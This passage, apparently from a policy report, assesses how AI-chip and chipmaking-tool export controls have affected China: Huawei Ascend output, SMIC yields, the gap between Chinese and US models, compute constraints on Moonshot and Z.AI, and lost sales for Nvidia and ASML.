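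Production has nevertheless grown quickly under the controls. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024, according to estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder, so output will have roughly tripled in two years. But much of that growth used foreign parts. Huawei evaded the controls to get 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American memory controls took effect. Epoch expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Production in 2027 will therefore be a better test of the controls than production in any year so far.

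Huawei's own target of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 is hard to compare with these estimates. The target includes existing stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei's main AI processors use two dies each, so the target would cover at most 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch's estimate. Huawei may have raised its plans since setting the target, or the reports may use "die" and "chip" loosely.

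### Yields at SMIC

A chipmaker's yield is the share of its chips that work. Estimates for SMIC vary widely, from as low as 20% for its 5 nm process to much higher figures for small 7 nm chips. Size matters because defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. The simplest formula is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those chips work, the same density of defects gives a yield of only 12% for a chip of 800 mm². By the same formula, a die of about 400 mm², the size in the Ascend 950, would have a yield of about 35%. The 665 mm² dies in its predecessor, the 910C, would be at about 18%.

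The 70% is an assumption, and a manufacturer can sell some defective processors with the faulty parts switched off. But the calculation helps explain why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, which depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did.

Low yields do not appear to be limiting Huawei at the moment. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², so a 35% yield gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 processors with two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate would then need about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI processors would use less than one month of that capacity, although they share it with phone chips and with chips from rivals such as Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to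 Tom's Hardware.

SMIC is also slow. An Ascend processor takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. SMIC's engineers therefore wait much longer than TSMC's to see the final result of any change they make.

It is unclear how much export controls have lowered SMIC's yields. Without EUV, SMIC needs extra exposures, which create more opportunities for error. But SMIC was already years behind TSMC when the Dutch government stopped EUV exports to China in 2019, so it would probably still have lower yields than TSMC even if it had been able to buy the machines.

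### How far behind Chinese models are

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

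The size of the gap depends on the test. On a public benchmark of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide, because developers cannot train on questions they have not seen.

The gap also changes with each release. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as part of a "remarkable closing of the gap" despite export controls. By October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leading American model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). In early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached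 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

Kimi K3 was also weaker at some tasks than expected from its general scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models gained it for an average of 20 flaws.

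The leading Chinese models do not depend on Chinese chips alone, so a small gap does not prove that the chip controls failed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300, and had used others in Thailand. He also accused it of large-scale distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, in this case from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Kratsios is right about the servers, Kimi K3 is evidence of weak enforcement. The B300 is far above every threshold in the American entry, so a stricter entry would have made no difference.

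### Computing power as a constraint on developers

The most direct evidence that controls work comes from Chinese developers' plans. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In July, Moonshot was already looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its next and much larger model, Kimi K4, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

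The American rule on overseas data centres had an effect within days of its announcement in November 2026. That week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices change for many reasons, but a sudden loss of Chinese demand would lower them.

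The forecast that Moonshot's release interval would double comes from anonymous sources. It assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule still allows smaller rentals. Moonshot could also reduce the delay by training a smaller model or using Huawei's chips, though training on those chips has been difficult. Epoch reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

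The effect of chip controls is also hard to separate from that of the American companies' measures against distillation. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in November. The Business Times attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and says the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Both restrictions tightened in the same months, so a slowdown in Chinese releases over the next year would not show which mattered more.

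Scarcity can also push developers to use their chips more efficiently. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is accurate, the same chips can now support more capable models. But American companies can use similar methods on far more hardware, so efficiency does not necessarily close the gap.

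### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Critics argue that the controls take revenue from the industry's leading companies and give it to Chinese competitors. Xin Qiang of Fudan University made the first part of this argument in Chen's December article for the Global Times, saying that ASML could not have reached its present size by relying only on the Dutch or European market. ASML and its competitors fund research from sales, so permanently losing Chinese customers could slow their development of new machines.

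The revenue figures partly support this argument. China's share of ASML's revenue was more than a third in 2024 and should be about 20% in 2026. But the 2024 share was unusually high, partly because Chinese factories were buying ahead of expected restrictions. Some of the revenue ASML is losing now came early, so it would be wrong to count both the stockpiling and the whole later decline as costs of the controls.

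Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. American controls are not the only reason for Nvidia's lost sales. China has its own import controls, which Moonshot also evaded to get its Nvidia chips, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

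Nvidia has probably lost less in the short term than these figures suggest. Epoch assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and reports that Nvidia may put less memory in future chips because of the shortage. While memory is scarce, Nvidia can use the stacks it would have put in chips for China to make chips for other customers.

In the longer term, Nvidia risks Chinese developers learning to do without it. Its software, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. If controls force Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find faults in CANN that Huawei can then fix. Epoch considers this plausible but says it has hardly begun, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

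The share of chipmaking tools that Chinese factories buy from Chinese suppliers would indicate how far domestic tools have replaced imports, but the current figure is not confirmed. Sales by the five largest foreign toolmakers show that Chinese factories still depended heavily on imports in 2024. Since then, several Chinese companies have extended their range. Huawei has set up a toolmaking business, SiCarrier, and Naura presented a machine for hybrid bonding in March 2026. Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, which allows very dense connections between stacked chips.

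These companies would probably have developed new tools even without controls, since Chinese subsidies began long before 2022. AMEC, for example, kept improving its etching tools after Wassenaar stopped controlling foreign ones. Naura also developed its own hybrid bonding machines, even though foreign ones are largely free of export controls.

Still, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers more reason to try local tools. Before 2022, they had little reason to risk production on an untested local tool when they could buy a proven one from Applied Materials. Fear of future controls may have had the same effect for tools that are still unlisted. To separate this effect from that of subsidies, researchers would need to compare how quickly Chinese suppliers gained customers for listed and unlisted tools with similar state support.

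### Why chip and tool entries work at different speeds

A chip control can affect a developer immediately, as Moonshot's cancelled deal shows. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so even a company with a large stock must keep buying to stay competitive. Stockpiling usually delays the effect of a chip or memory control for only a year or two. By the end of 2026, for example, Huawei will have used up its share of the HBM that Chinese companies bought in late 2024.

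But governments have to revise chip entries often. Nvidia designed products to fall just below the first American thresholds, and Chinese chips are now passing those thresholds. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, above both the American threshold of 4,800 and the EU's 6,000. Refusing to sell China an A100, with a TPP of 4,992, therefore denies it a chip slower than one it already makes. The refusal still has some value while Huawei cannot make enough Ascends, but less as production grows.

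Tool controls work more slowly than chip controls but can last much longer. The wavelength test that covers EUV machines has not needed tightening so far. SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV, but the disadvantage became clearer as TSMC moved on to denser chips. TSMC's 3 nm process, which Nvidia uses for its newest chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. Epoch expects the difference to remain about twofold until 2030, and does not expect China to produce its own EUV machines before then.

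Timing matters more for tools than for chips because a tool keeps working after a control takes effect. Chinese factories can keep using their stockpiled immersion scanners for decades if they can maintain them. EUV machines were never delivered to China, so factories there had no stock to draw on.

Restrictions on memory-making tools may be the next to slow China. Epoch uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch calculates that even in an optimistic scenario for all Chinese memory makers, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably produce in 2028. That would still be equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s, at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. Restricting the tools CXMT needs would have little effect on how many chips Huawei can make this year, but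 could considerably reduce its output in 2030.

Huawei is also trying to make up for its lack of EUV by stacking layers of processor circuits. It reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, and it plans to use the method in AI processors from 2030. The method depends on hybrid bonding machines, which Chinese buyers are already ordering. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in making one type of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.
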